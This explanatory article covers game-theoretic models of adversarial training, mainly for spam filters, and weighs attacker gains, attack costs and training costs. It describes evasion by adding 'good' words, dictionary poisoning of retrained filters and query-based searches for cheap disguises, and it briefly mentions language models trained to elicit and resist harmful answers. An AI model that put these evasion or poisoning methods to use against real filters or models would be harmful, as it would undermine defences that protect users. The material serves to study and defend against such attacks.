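# Attack gains, attack costs and training costs in game-theoretic adversarial training

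## Adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a learner

In adversarial training, developers create inputs that make a machine learning model err, label them correctly and train the model on them so that it resists similar inputs later. Researchers commonly describe this as a game between a learner, who trains and runs the model, and an attacker, who alters data to make the model err. Each player's payoff, or utility, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. In most work on adversarial training, the payoff is based only on the model's error, which the attacker wants high and the learner wants low. A more economic treatment also counts what a successful attack is worth, what the attacker spends on it, and what the learner spends on training data and model updates.

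Spam filtering is the classic example. A spam filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes (here spam and legitimate mail), and it learns from labeled messages. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Once the filters could detect these tricks, spammers found new ones. The paper was among the first to treat this contest formally as a game in which both sides have gains and costs.

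Attackers can still evade spam filters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports tests of altered text messages on openly available spam detectors and on filtering apps for Android and iOS, and every app was considerably vulnerable. Attackers also have better tools than they had in 2004. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), misleading alterations that large language models designed with automated guidance were more effective than random changes.

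### Evasion and poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The field has no agreed definition, but Goodfellow (2018) prefers this one in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. It does not require the alteration to be small or invisible, or the attempt to succeed. Including failed attempts matters for any account of payoffs, because they also use the attacker's resources.

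Attackers can act at two stages. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that training produces a faulty model.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied how spammers can evade two common types of filter. Both types give every word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail, and block a message when the sum of its weights exceeds a threshold. A spammer can therefore leave the advertisement unchanged and append "good" words until the sum falls below the threshold. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message needed an additional total of −1 to get through, equivalent to a hundred words of weight −0.01. Adding random dictionary words raised the sum, because so much spam already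 contained random words. Adding 150 or fewer words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam got half of the blocked spam past either filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 words to achieve this.

Poisoning exploits the retraining that keeps a filter up to date with new mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues considered an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on the mail its users receive. Their attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary. The filter trains on these as spam, learns to associate ordinary words with spam, and starts blocking legitimate mail. Users who can no longer trust the filter turn it off and then see the spam. In the experiments, 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless to most users. That 1% figure makes the attack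 look somewhat smaller than it was, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the messages, the attacker's mail held more than six times as many words as all the original mail together.

### How standard adversarial training works

Adversarial training is mainly a defence against evasion. The version that most later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the learner's problem as

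$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. The attacker chooses an alteration $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, which changes the input to $x+\delta$. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model does on an input, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the data. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the alteration that raises the loss most for each input. In the outer part, the learner picks the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

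Nobody can solve this exactly for a large model, so the learner approximates it in a loop:

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. Hold the model fixed and search for the worst alteration of each input. The usual method, projected gradient descent, computes in which direction a small change would raise the loss, takes a step that way, moves the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it has strayed outside, and repeats.
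3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs, with the original labels.
4. Return to the first step with the new model, which may have new weaknesses.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ expresses the attack budget, a fixed limit on how much the attacker may alter an input. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes the limit as $c(\delta)\le\varepsilon$, where $c$ measures the cost of an alteration and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum cost allowed. For a spam filter, $c$ might count the words that the spammer adds or removes, and $\varepsilon$ might be 30. Because words are either present or absent, a search that tries one change after another often replaces the gradient steps. Only spam needs altering, since the senders of legitimate mail don't want it misclassified.

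Adversarial training gives partial protection. Mądry and colleagues trained one network on small colour photographs and another on handwritten digits. Against their strongest attacks, the first had a robust accuracy (the share of inputs a model judges correctly under a stated attack) of 46%, and the second had more than 89%. The US standards institute NIST (2025) still lists adversarial training among the few defences that have proven resilient, but notes that it is expensive and usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs judged correctly.

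### What the formula leaves out

The min-max formula assumes that the attacker alters every input to do the most harm, although most mail in an inbox comes from people who are not trying to fool anyone. Goodfellow compares a defended model with an undefended one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The defended model did better under attack and worse on clean images. If all errors are equally bad, it is the better choice only when attackers have altered at least about 7.1% of the inputs. This calculation treats the share of altered inputs as independent of the model, but Goodfellow concedes that more vulnerable models may attract more attacks. Attackers decide this share, so the learner has to know what they would gain from attacking in order to predict it.

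The formula also ignores differences in what attacks are worth. The loss depends on how wrong the filter is about a message, so a fraudulent bank notice that empties someone's account can have the same loss as an advertisement for pills. The formula also treats the budget for alterations as a hard limit. If the budget is 30 words, the spammer can alter up to 30 without penalty but can never alter more. Real spammers face a more gradual penalty. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not alter a message so heavily that it no longer sells the product. Finally, the learner minimises a loss that does not include the computing time training takes for all those searches.

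In *Playing to Learn Better*, Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020) similarly object that adversarial training does not explicitly model the two players' costs, penalties and rewards. They add that a heavily hardened model may be unnecessary for clean data, which a lower-cost model could handle equally well.

A learner can ignore the attacker's payoffs if the worst-case loss is close to zero, because then no alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model, regardless of the attacker's goals or the resources the attacker is willing to use. But a learner with a robust accuracy of 46% is far from that point and has to consider which attacks will actually occur.

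### Where adversarial training data comes from

The loop above uses adversarial examples that the learner simulates. Generating them takes computing time but no new labelling, since an altered spam message is still spam. The simulated attacks may not resemble real ones, however. NIST describes a case involving a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using any optimisation. Adversarial training can also use alterations generated in other ways, and Vorobeychik notes that a learner could generate them from a model of how human attackers behave.

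A learner can also collect real attacks. The spammer then does the work of crafting the messages, while the learner has to gather and label them and bears the harm from whatever gets through in the meantime. Users may do some of the learner's work. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages labelled by volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, who made a fair number of mistakes. Their preliminary results suggested that frequent retraining on fresh mail was effective against good-word attacks.

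Mail collected to train a spam filter can include messages planted by a poisoner. The poisoner spends resources making and sending them, and the learner either spends resources on screening or ends up with a damaged filter. Labels don't distinguish the planted messages from the rest, because the dictionary messages of Nelson and colleagues are spam and are correctly labeled. Nelson and colleagues instead measured each suspect message's effect by training small filters with and without it, and rejected messages that did too much harm. In preliminary tests, this method caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against a narrower attack, in which the planted messages contained words from one email that the attacker wanted blocked, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

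### Kinds of game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The min-max formula describes such a game because the learner minimizes the same quantity that the attacker maximizes. Costs make the game no longer zero-sum, since the hour a spammer spends rewriting a message is a loss to the spammer but not a gain to the email provider. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) reports the objection that zero-sum models are too pessimistic because they ignore such costs and assume that the attacker's only aim is to harm the learner.

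The term "non-zero-sum" has a second use in this literature, unrelated to gains or costs in the economic sense. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use it this way in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In standard adversarial training, both players work with a smooth loss, because the error itself jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. But an attacker who maximises this loss can choose an alteration that causes no error over one that does. Suppose there are ten classes. One alteration leaves the model with a probability of 0.11 for the right class, 0.09 for one wrong class and 0.10 for each of the others, so the model is still correct by a narrow margin. Another gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which is an error. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, is about 2.21 in the first case and 0.71 in the second,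 so the attacker picks the first alteration, which fails. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the lead of a wrong class over the right one, while the learner still minimises the loss. The problem does not arise for a spam filter with two classes, because anything that lowers the probability of "spam" raises that of "legitimate".

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. It suits games in which players choose without seeing each other's move. Dalvi and colleagues considered it for spam filtering but found that computing one would generally be intractable, because there are so many possible filters and strategies for altering messages. They instead had the players respond to each other in turn.

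In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move first, and the follower sees it and responds. This fits a provider who releases a filter that spammers can then probe. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) explains that such a game takes the form of one optimisation problem inside another, with the leader choosing the best filter given that the follower will choose the best reply to it. According to Goodfellow, a learner who moves second can train on the attacks and usually wins, but defending first against an attacker who adapts is extremely difficult. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) cautions that the Stackelberg model can be too pessimistic, since it gives the attacker full knowledge of the filter.

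In a Bayesian game, each player may be one of several types, which can differ in their costs, for example, and the opponent knows only how probable each type is. A provider may not know whether rewriting a message costs a spammer a tenth of a cent or a whole cent, so it has to choose the filter that does best on average over the possibilities. A game can be both Bayesian and Stackelberg.

### The general payoffs

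Dasgupta and colleagues give both players a payoff of the same shape: the probability of success times the value of success, minus a cost. With a penalty for failed attacks, and with the learner's costs split up, the attacker's utility per message is

$$U_A = p\,G-(1-p)\,F-C_A$$

and the learner's utility over the period in which the model is in use is

$$U_L = V-C_{\text{gen}}-C_{\text{upd}}-C_{\text{run}}$$

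In the first line, $p$ is the probability that the altered message gets through, $G$ is the gain if it does, $F$ is the penalty if it does not, and $C_A$ is the attack cost, which covers making and sending the message. In the second, $V$ is the value of the model's correct outputs minus the harm from its errors. The learner subtracts the generation cost (producing adversarial training data), the update cost (changing a model already in use), and the cost of running the model.

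An attacker who earns nothing by not attacking will attack only if $U_A$ is above zero. In an invented example, a spammer spends 0.4 cents per message, earns 2 cents from each one that gets through, and faces no penalty. If half the messages get through, the spammer makes an average profit of 0.6 cents per message sent. If adversarial training lowers $p$ to 0.1, the spammer loses an average of 0.2 cents per message and would do better to stop. The break-even point is $p=0.2$, so a filter that still lets through almost a fifth of altered messages would end this attack. The learner could not have worked this out from the min-max formula.

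The formula is the special case of these payoffs in which the attacker's gain equals the learner's loss, there is no penalty, the attack cost is zero within the budget and infinite beyond it, the learner's three costs are zero, and the attacker targets every input.

Defining the general game is easier than assigning values to its gains and costs. A spammer's gain is in money, researchers tend to measure attack costs in words changed, and a learner's results are usually reported as accuracy. These quantities need a common unit before one can be subtracted from another. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows all of the other's gains and costs. They granted that this is unlikely in practice, but thought it plausible that each side could at least roughly estimate the other's figures and its own.

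## What a successful attack is worth to the attacker

An attacker's gain is what a successful attack brings in before costs, and it usually differs from the learner's loss from the same attack. A delivered spam message might earn its sender a fraction of a cent, while the reader loses a few seconds and the email provider pays to store it. When a filter blocks a genuine job offer, the learner's loss is large and the spammer gains nothing.

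### Gain and disguise in the first classification game

Dalvi and colleagues gave each player a value for every combination of the filter's verdict and the message's true class. In their experiments, the spammer received 20 for each spam message that got through and 0 otherwise. The learner received 1 for each correct verdict, lost 1 for each spam message that got through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 (depending on the run) for each legitimate message that the filter blocked. The two utilities are

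$$U_A=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\big[u_A(f(A(x)),y)-W(x,A(x))\big]$$

$$U_L=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\big[u_L(f(A(x)),y)-M(x)\big]$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is the probability of a message $x$ of class $y$, $A(x)$ is the message after the spammer's changes, and $f$ gives the class the filter assigns. The values above are $u_A$ and $u_L$. $W$ is the spammer's cost of making the changes, and $M$ is the learner's cost of measuring the filter's features. Measurement is almost free for spam but can be expensive in other areas, such as counter-terrorism.

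The spammer leaves a message alone if it would get through anyway. Otherwise, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get it past the filter, and makes them only if

$$W_{\min}<u_A(\text{pass},\text{spam})-u_A(\text{block},\text{spam})$$

In the notation of the general payoffs, the right-hand side is $G+F$, because a successful disguise earns the gain and also avoids the penalty for failure. With a gain of 20, no penalty and a cost of 1 per added word, a disguise of more than 20 words isn't worthwhile. The gain sets a limit much like the attack budget in standard adversarial training. But this spammer also cares about costs below the limit, since a successful 12-word disguise leaves a profit of 8 and a thirteenth word would reduce it to 7.

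The learner can use the same rule in reverse. For each incoming message, it identifies which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. An innocent-looking message is suspect if it is the lowest-cost disguise for a common kind of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer changed anything and all 481 after the spammer added words. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one 164. These results are optimistic because the adjusted filter was given the spammer's exact gain and costs.

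The experiment also shows that the spammer's gain can differ from the learner's loss. Adding words got another 387 spam messages through, which were worth 7,740 to the spammer before costs. The learner lost 774, since each of these messages changed from a correct verdict worth 1 to an error worth −1. A change of units could make the two figures equal, but the game would still not be zero-sum because of the spammer's costs.

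Later papers disagree about what this work did. Dasgupta and Collins classify the game as zero-sum and write that both players use a Nash equilibrium strategy. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* also lists it among zero-sum approaches. But in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) write that this work computes only best responses, with each player adapting once.

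The original paper agrees with Dritsoula and colleagues. It proves that an equilibrium exists in a special case, where each possible alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but the filter in its main experiments comes from one move by the spammer and one reply by the learner. When Dalvi and colleagues let a word-adding spammer and the learner continue, the two players never reached an equilibrium, and the learner's utility alternated between two values. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so spammers dropped them, and then the words looked innocent again.

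### The argument for zero-sum models

Many researchers still set the attacker's gain equal to the learner's loss. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains one language model to write prompts that draw out harmful answers and another to resist them. On such prompts, the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead gives the two models separate reward functions.

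The argument for the zero-sum version assumes that the attacker wants the model to make errors, that all errors count alike, and that the learner's loss measures those errors. If so, whatever raises the learner's loss also raises the attacker's gain, and one number can represent both. These assumptions are easy to check for a spammer who profits only from delivered mail.

This spammer wants only one of the two errors a filter can make. Blocking legitimate mail is worth nothing to the spammer, although in Dalvi and colleagues' tables the learner loses at least ten times as much from it as from missing a spam message. A zero-sum attacker who could alter legitimate mail would try to get it blocked, and the learner would have to defend against this. Some attackers do want legitimate mail blocked, such as Nelson and colleagues' poisoner, who hoped that users would turn the filter off. The filter's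 designer therefore has to work out which kind of attacker it faces.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 100 sensitive ones and 900 others. Mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one had a cost of 200, and every other error had a cost between 1 and 5. An attack that pushed images towards random wrong classes lowered a model's accuracy from 68.3% to 57.0% and raised its average cost from 6.47 to 8.44. An attack designed to raise the expected cost lowered accuracy only to 60.1% but raised the average cost to 13.94. When the learner predicted the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable class, the average cost under this second attack fell to 3.50 and accuracy fell to 49.2%.

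Hartnett and colleagues chose the costs themselves, so the sizes of these effects mean little outside the experiment. The results show that an attacker can do more harm while causing fewer errors. But the game is still zero-sum, because they assume that the attacker wants whatever harms the learner. That assumption doesn't fit a spammer, who earns more from an advertisement that sells more, regardless of how much it annoys its readers.

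Finally, the learner's loss is an imperfect measure of errors even with only two classes. The problem that Robey and colleagues found does not arise in that case, and the loss ranks alterations correctly, but it exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose a filter delivers any message that it rates less than 50% likely to be spam. If a spam message scores 40%, the usual logarithmic loss is 0.92. Adding more good words might lower the score to 1% and raise the loss to 4.61, which is five times as high, but the message reaches the same inbox and earns the spammer the same amount. A spammer who pays for each word would stop once the message got through, while an attacker who maximises the loss would keep adding words until the budget ran out.

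### Separate cost functions

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) objects that zero-sum models are often "overly pessimistic". A fraudster's goal of making as much money as possible from stolen account details conflicts with the email provider's goal of catching spam without blocking legitimate mail, but the two goals are not exact opposites. A provider that prepares for the greatest possible damage may therefore choose a worse filter than necessary.

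They give each player a separate cost function to minimise. In the version based on logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a class, these are

$$\text{Learner:}\quad \sum_i c^L_i\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i z_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Sender:}\quad \sum_i c^A_i\,\log\!\big(1+e^{z_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i\lVert x'_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

The filter has weights $w$ and gives the altered message $x'_i$ a score $z_i$, which is positive if the message looks like spam. The label $y_i$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The factors $c^L_i$ and $c^A_i$ set how much message $i$ matters to the learner and the sender, respectively. The learner also incurs a penalty for large weights, scaled by $\rho_L$, and the sender incurs one for changing the $n$ messages, scaled by $\rho_A$.

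The sender in this model stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not, and wants every message to get through. On legitimate mail, the sender and the learner have the same loss. On spam, their interests conflict, but their losses change by different amounts. When a spam message's score falls from 40% to 1%, the learner's loss rises by 3.69, while the sender's falls by only 0.50. The sender's loss function therefore gives little reward for lowering the score of a message that already gets through.

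Brückner and colleagues assume that the players move at the same time, so they look for a Nash equilibrium. They need it to be unique, because if there are two and each player follows a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are smooth and strongly convex, and each player chooses from a bounded, closed and convex set. To guarantee that there is only one, they add three conditions:

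- The two losses must have the same second derivative with respect to the score.
- The product of $\rho_L$ and $\rho_A$ must be large enough. If all messages have equal weight in the logistic version, $\rho_L\rho_A\ge 1$ is sufficient.
- The two players must give each message the same weight, or else the cost of changing one message must not depend on the changes to others.

The condition on the product means that the learner has to restrict its filter more strongly when senders face little penalty for changing their mail. In tests, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when the product was a quarter of the required size. When it was smaller still, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

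Brückner and colleagues used four collections in their email experiments, the largest with 169,612 messages from an email provider. They trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail, and tested them on later mail divided into 20 periods per collection. They scored the filters by the F-measure, which combines the share of spam that the filter blocks with the share of blocked messages that are spam. Their equilibrium version of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, was significantly better than the ordinary version in 65 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 2.

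They also tested a worst-case filter, designed for a sender who could delete up to 25 words from each spam message. The equilibrium support vector machine beat it in 57 comparisons and lost in 3. The worst-case filter also did slightly worse than the ordinary support vector machine, with 20 wins and 30 losses. These results support the charge that the worst-case approach is too pessimistic, but the payoffs weren't the only difference between the worst-case and equilibrium models. The equilibrium sender could also add words, not just delete them.

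A filter trained for an adaptive sender performs worse when the sender does not adapt. On unaltered mail from the email provider, the equilibrium form of logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.924, compared with 0.957 for the ordinary form. When the sender made the equilibrium changes, the equilibrium form scored 0.925 and the ordinary form 0.912. The equilibrium filter therefore has the higher expected F-measure only if the probability of such changes is at least about 72%. On a collection of mailing-list messages, this threshold is about 14%.

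None of these experiments measured what a delivered message is worth to a spammer. Brückner and colleagues had no information about this, so they weighted all messages equally. They also found that they could learn almost nothing about the right value of $\rho_A$ from recent mail, and fixed it at values that worked well in general. The results support giving the two players separate cost functions, but they do not show whether a learner could estimate the attacker's function in practice.

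### Defending without knowing the attacker's motives

This difficulty suggests a reply on behalf of zero-sum training: the learner rarely knows what attackers want, and training for the worst case does not require it to know. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, make this reply precise, although they argue for an alternative. They describe an attacker's motive by a function $u(y,\hat y)$, which gives the value, between 0 and 1, of having an input of class $y$ labelled $\hat y$. Adversarial training is then equivalent to

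$$\min_f\ \max_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta_u)\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_u$ is the alteration that an attacker with motive $u$ would choose. An attacker who values every error at 1 causes at least as many errors as any other attacker with the same set of possible alterations. A bound on the errors this attacker can cause therefore holds for every motive. The bound applies only to the number of errors, however, and Hartnett and colleagues' attack on cost did more harm with fewer errors.

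In experiments by Ehrenberg and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 93.1% to 79.8%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.5% against an attacker who wanted any error, but averaged 69.9% against attackers who wanted one particular wrong label for each class. Training against the exact labels such an attacker wanted raised accuracy by a further 6 to 10 points on average.

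A learner will seldom know an attacker's motive exactly, so Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested training with much vaguer knowledge. In one experiment, the learner knew only that the attacker wanted animals mistaken for vehicles or vehicles for animals. Compared with standard adversarial training, training for such attackers raised accuracy against the worst of them from 67.4% to 73.4%, and clean accuracy from 79.8% to 85.1%. Against an attacker who wanted any error, it lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 33.4%.

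If an attacker alters every input, the learner gains 6.0 points by guessing the motive correctly and loses 12.1 by guessing wrongly, so it should rely on the guess only if it is at least 67% likely to be right. If half of the inputs are unaltered, the improvement in clean accuracy lowers this threshold to about 38%. Worst-case training is therefore reasonable for a learner that knows very little and faces frequent attacks, but it is harder to justify when attacks are rarer or the attacker's business is well understood.

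### When the attacker keeps the reward after detection

In the models so far, a blocked attack earns the attacker nothing. Dritsoula and colleagues study attackers who keep their reward even if the learner detects them. For example, the developer of a malicious phone app may earn money from fake advertising clicks for weeks before the app store removes the app. The developer keeps that money but loses the app's later income, and this loss is the detection cost.

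If attack $v$ has reward $R(v)$, detection probability $\pi(v)$ and detection cost $D$, the attacker's expected utility is

$$U_A(v)=R(v)-D\,\pi(v)$$

In terms of the general payoffs, the gain here is $R(v)$ and the failure penalty is $D-R(v)$, with any attack cost already subtracted from the reward. The learner's payoff is the negative of the attacker's utility, minus the expected cost of false alarms. The attacker's lost future income therefore counts as a saving for the learner, which makes sense for an app store if honest apps take over the advertising space.

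In this game, the learner should play the same way whether or not its immediate harm from an attack equals the attacker's reward. That harm occurs before detection, so no detection rule can change it.

Both players usually have to randomise. If the store always removed apps above a fixed level of suspicious activity, developers would stay just below it. An attacker will randomise between attacks only if they are equally profitable, since otherwise the attacker would use the most profitable one every time. For any two attacks $v$ and $w$ that the attacker uses in equilibrium, therefore,

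$$R(v)-D\,\pi(v)=R(w)-D\,\pi(w)=u$$

where $u$ is the attacker's equilibrium utility. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(v)=\frac{R(v)-u}{D}$$

The probability of detection rises linearly with the attacker's reward, with slope $1/D$. The learner should therefore judge activity by how much it would earn an attacker, which may have little to do with how unusual the activity looks.

A similar condition determines how often the attacker uses each attack. Let $a$ be the share of developers who are malicious, $\alpha(v)$ the share of them who choose $v$, $N(v)$ the share of honest developers whose apps look like $v$, and $B$ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging $v$ saves the store $a\,\alpha(v)D$ on average and costs it $(1-a)N(v)B$. The store will randomise only if these are equal, so

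$$\alpha(v)=\frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{B}{D}\cdot N(v)$$

for every attack that the store sometimes flags and sometimes lets through. Among these attacks, the attacker copies the proportions of honest behaviour.

In an invented example, half of all developers are malicious. Their apps can show light, medium or heavy advertising activity, earning them $1,000, $3,000 or $4,000 before any review. Detection costs them $5,000, and removing an honest app costs the store $10,000. The formula gives $\alpha(v)=2N(v)$ for the medium and heavy levels, and the remaining malicious developers choose the light level. The store never flags light activity, because flagging it would save $1,000 on average but cost $3,500. Light activity therefore earns a guaranteed $1,000, and the other two levels must earn the same on average.

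| Activity | Reward | Share of honest apps | Share of malicious apps | Probability of detection | Attacker's expected utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light | $1,000 | 70% | 40% | 0% | $1,000 |
| Medium | $3,000 | 20% | 40% | 40% | $1,000 |
| Heavy | $4,000 | 10% | 20% | 60% | $1,000 |

The store can produce these probabilities by choosing a threshold at random for each app. It flags medium and heavy activity with probability 40%, only heavy activity with probability 20%, and nothing with probability 40%. It loses an average of $1,200 per app, with $500 from malicious apps and $700 from false alarms. With any fixed rule that developers could learn, it would lose at least $2,000. For example, if it always flagged only heavy activity, every malicious developer would choose the medium level, and the store would lose $1,500 to them and $500 to false alarms.

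If heavy activity earned $5,000 instead of $4,000, the store would detect it 80% of the time instead of 60%. Malicious developers would choose it just as often as before and still earn $1,000 on average. But if a false alarm cost $20,000 instead of $10,000, they would abandon light activity and earn $3,000. In simulations by Dritsoula and colleagues, the attacker's payoff also rose in steps as false alarms became more expensive. They did not test the model on records of real attacks.

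The linear rule depends on the attacker keeping the reward even when detected. Dritsoula and colleagues note that ordinary spam filtering does not fit their model, because nobody reads a blocked message. If detection removed the reward and had no other cost, the attacker would compare attacks by $(1-\pi)R$ instead. The learner would then need detection probabilities of 0%, 67% and 75% to make rewards of $1,000, $3,000 and $4,000 equally attractive while leaving the smallest attack undetected.

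## What an adversarial example costs the attacker

The attack cost $C_A$ in the general payoffs includes both fixed and recurring costs. The attacker incurs fixed costs once, however many messages follow. These include learning how the target behaves and building a substitute model, an imitation of the target on which the attacker can test alterations in private. The costs that recur with each adversarial example are money, computing time, test queries for that input, and any usefulness the input loses when altered.

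In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) focus on how much less useful an attack becomes to the attacker when it is changed. Their spammer starts from the message that makes the best sales pitch, and every change makes it sell less. Removing the product's name hurts the pitch more than removing most other words. A credit card fraudster can avoid suspicion by skipping some purchases, but then steals less.

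A spammer pays for computing whether or not the message arrives, but a weaker sales pitch matters only if the message reaches someone. Strictly, this lost usefulness reduces the gain $G$ and does not belong in $C_A$. If a disguise lowers the value of a delivered message by 1 cent and half the messages arrive, the disguise costs an average of 0.5 cents per message sent. Subtracting the full cent for every message sent would overstate the cost.

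### Finding the cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter. Lowd and Meek's spammer has to learn about it by sending test messages and seeing which ones it blocks. The goal is to find the cheapest message that gets through:

$$\min_{x\,:\,f(x)=\text{pass}} a(x),\qquad a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^{*}|$$

Here $x^{*}$ is the ideal spam message, $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the altered message, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit.

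For a filter that adds up weights, the difficulty depends on the features. If they vary continuously, the cheapest disguise changes only one of them, the one with the highest ratio of weight to price. The spammer can estimate these ratios with a manageable number of queries and get as close to the minimum cost as desired. Words are harder, because each is either present or absent and the spammer usually has to combine several changes. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. But if all words have the same price, a simple procedure finds a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum:

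1. Start with a legitimate message that gets through, and count each difference from the ideal spam message as a change.
2. Undo any change that the message can do without and still get through.
3. Replace any two changes with a single different one if the message still gets through.
4. Repeat until neither kind of step lowers the cost.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this against two spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which learn their word weights differently. They used three lists of words that a spammer might try, and ran the procedure 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list. The medians were:

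| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half the adversarial examples had a cost within 17% of the minimum for the word list, and none had a cost more than 50% above it. The medians exclude runs in which the search never started, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy.

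The table shows a trade-off between fixed costs and costs per copy. Against naive Bayes, the full dictionary takes 238,000 more queries than the random list and changes 8 fewer words. Suppose that a query costs 0.01 cents and that each changed word lowers the expected revenue from each copy by 0.001 cents. The extra queries then cost $23.80 and save 0.008 cents per copy, so the spammer must send at least 297,500 copies to recover their cost. A smaller operation does better with the random list, even though its message is clumsier.

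A real spammer would probably need fewer queries than this, since Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse, not to save queries. The spammer also doesn't have to learn the whole filter. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) explains that, for a broad class of filters, the number of queries needed to learn the complete boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find one evasion of nearly minimal cost does not have to.

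A learner can also influence how many queries and words an attacker needs. The naive Bayes filter took more of both to evade, because it had fewer large weights for the spammer to exploit. According to *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, randomising the filter also helps, since an attacker who doesn't know the exact filter has to make more changes to evade it at the same rate.

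### Budgets, minimum costs and penalties

Vorobeychik describes three ways to put an attack cost into the attacker's problem. If $g(\delta)$ is what the attacker gets from alteration $\delta$ and $c(\delta)$ is its cost, they are

$$\max_{c(\delta)\le\varepsilon} g(\delta),\qquad \min_{\delta\ \text{succeeds}} c(\delta),\qquad \max_{\delta}\,\big[g(\delta)-\lambda\,c(\delta)\big]$$

An attacker with a budget ignores cost up to the limit $\varepsilon$. An attacker who minimises cost must still succeed, however high that cost is. Only an attacker who faces a cost penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, compares gain with cost and sometimes decides not to attack.

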